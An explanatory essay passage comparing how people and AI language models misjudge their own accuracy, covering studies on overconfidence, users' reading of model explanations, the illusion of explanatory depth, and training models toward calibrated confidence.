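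Critics of this research objected, as with Humanity's Last Exam, that the choice of questions exaggerates overconfidence. In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting asked people which of two German cities had more inhabitants. When they drew the cities at random, overconfidence almost disappeared. It reappeared on an ordinary set of general-knowledge questions, which test writers tend to choose because the obvious answer is wrong. People are therefore less overconfident in everyday judgements than the classic experiments suggest, and the same may be true of models. But a model's usual cues don't work for obscure facts, and people often ask models about those.

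Trent Cash and colleagues gave people and models the same tasks in a study published in 2025. Both predicted the winners of American football games and Oscars, answered questions about trivia and university life, and identified drawings in a game like Pictionary. The models were older versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. Both people and models were generally overconfident, and the models' confidence was only slightly better than people's as a guide to accuracy.

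This is better evidence for comparing models with people than AA-Omniscience scores are, because Jackson and colleagues tested only models, so we would have to rely on intuition about how people would do. Most people asked for the heating value of coal coke would presumably say they had no idea. Questions like that could make people look much better than models, whereas both had some basis for their football predictions.

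### Confidence that users supply

Even a well-calibrated model can mislead people if its words don't convey how uncertain it is. In a 2025 study, Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these judgements with the models' own probabilities and with whether the answers were right.

People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Their judgements also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' probabilities did. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect each model's probability, for instance by adding a phrase that expressed uncertainty, people estimated accuracy better and were better at telling right answers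 from wrong ones.

The useful information was available, but the default explanations left it out. Wording that reflects a model's confidence helps only if the model's probabilities are informative. If a model assigns 95% to a false answer, such wording will make the answer more persuasive. Most participants had little independent knowledge of the subjects, so the results apply best to people who consult a model because they don't know the answer, which is probably the most common case.

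### Explaining how a zip works

People misjudge some kinds of knowledge more than others. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked students to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, and rated their understanding lower afterwards. Many discovered while writing that they couldn't explain how the parts worked together. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

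The drop was much smaller when people rated their knowledge of facts, such as the capitals of countries, and there was little or no drop for the plots of films or for procedures such as baking biscuits. One likely reason is that people find out quickly whether they can recall a capital, but seldom have to explain how a lock works. They can also see and operate the parts of a device, and may mistake this familiarity for being able to explain how it works.

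The illusion resembles the failures of models that can define a concept but can't apply it. Trying to explain the zip made people less confident, though, whereas a model usually produces a fluent explanation whether or not it is right, so trying to explain may give it no sign that it is wrong. Humanity's Last Exam provides weak evidence of this. Models had to give an explanation and a confidence score with each answer, and the early models were still extremely overconfident. The evidence is indirect because nobody asked those models for their confidence before they explained. Repeating the students' procedure with a current model, using the same devices and rating scale, would settle the question and cost less than most benchmarks.

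### Learning from past errors

Cash and colleagues found the clearest difference between people and models in the estimates they gave of their own performance after the tasks. People who had done worse than they expected tended to lower their estimates, though not always by enough, while ChatGPT and Gemini often didn't lower theirs. In the drawing game, Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 drawings. It identified fewer than one on average, but afterwards estimated that it had identified about 14.

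Gemini's result is an extreme case, and newer models are much better at interpreting pictures. Later evidence is also more mixed. In December 2025, Casey Barkan and colleagues offered models tasks that earned money if they succeeded and lost money if they failed, and showed them their earlier results. All the models began overconfident. Some became less so after failures and then chose better which tasks to accept, while others hardly adjusted. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success. This differs from the earlier finding that models did not use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer, perhaps because accepting a paid task is a more explicit decision than answering a question.

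People's ability to adjust their confidence is limited too. In 1980 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained volunteers over several sessions of 200 questions, with detailed feedback on their calibration. Nearly all the improvement came after the first session, and it carried over only partly to other kinds of judgement. When American weather forecasters give a 70% chance of rain, however, it rains about 70% of the time. They make similar predictions every day and soon learn whether they were right. Someone estimating how well they understand a lock rarely has that practice or feedback.

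A model in ordinary use has even less opportunity to learn. Its adjustable values don't change during a conversation, so it can use a past error only if the error is still in its input or if some memory system supplies it. Developers can provide the missing feedback in training. In 2025 Mehul Damani and colleagues had models state a confidence q with every answer and rewarded them with

reward = r − (q − r)²

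where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 90% earns 0.27. The best policy is to state the true chance, and a model also earns more by raising that chance. The researchers found that this training greatly improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy, while the usual right-or-wrong reward tended to make calibration worse.

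This is learning from past errors, since each wrong answer given with high confidence changes the model. But it happens before release, on questions whose answers the developer already has. A lawyer who catches a model inventing a case can correct it for the rest of that conversation, but the correction does not change the model that the next lawyer uses.
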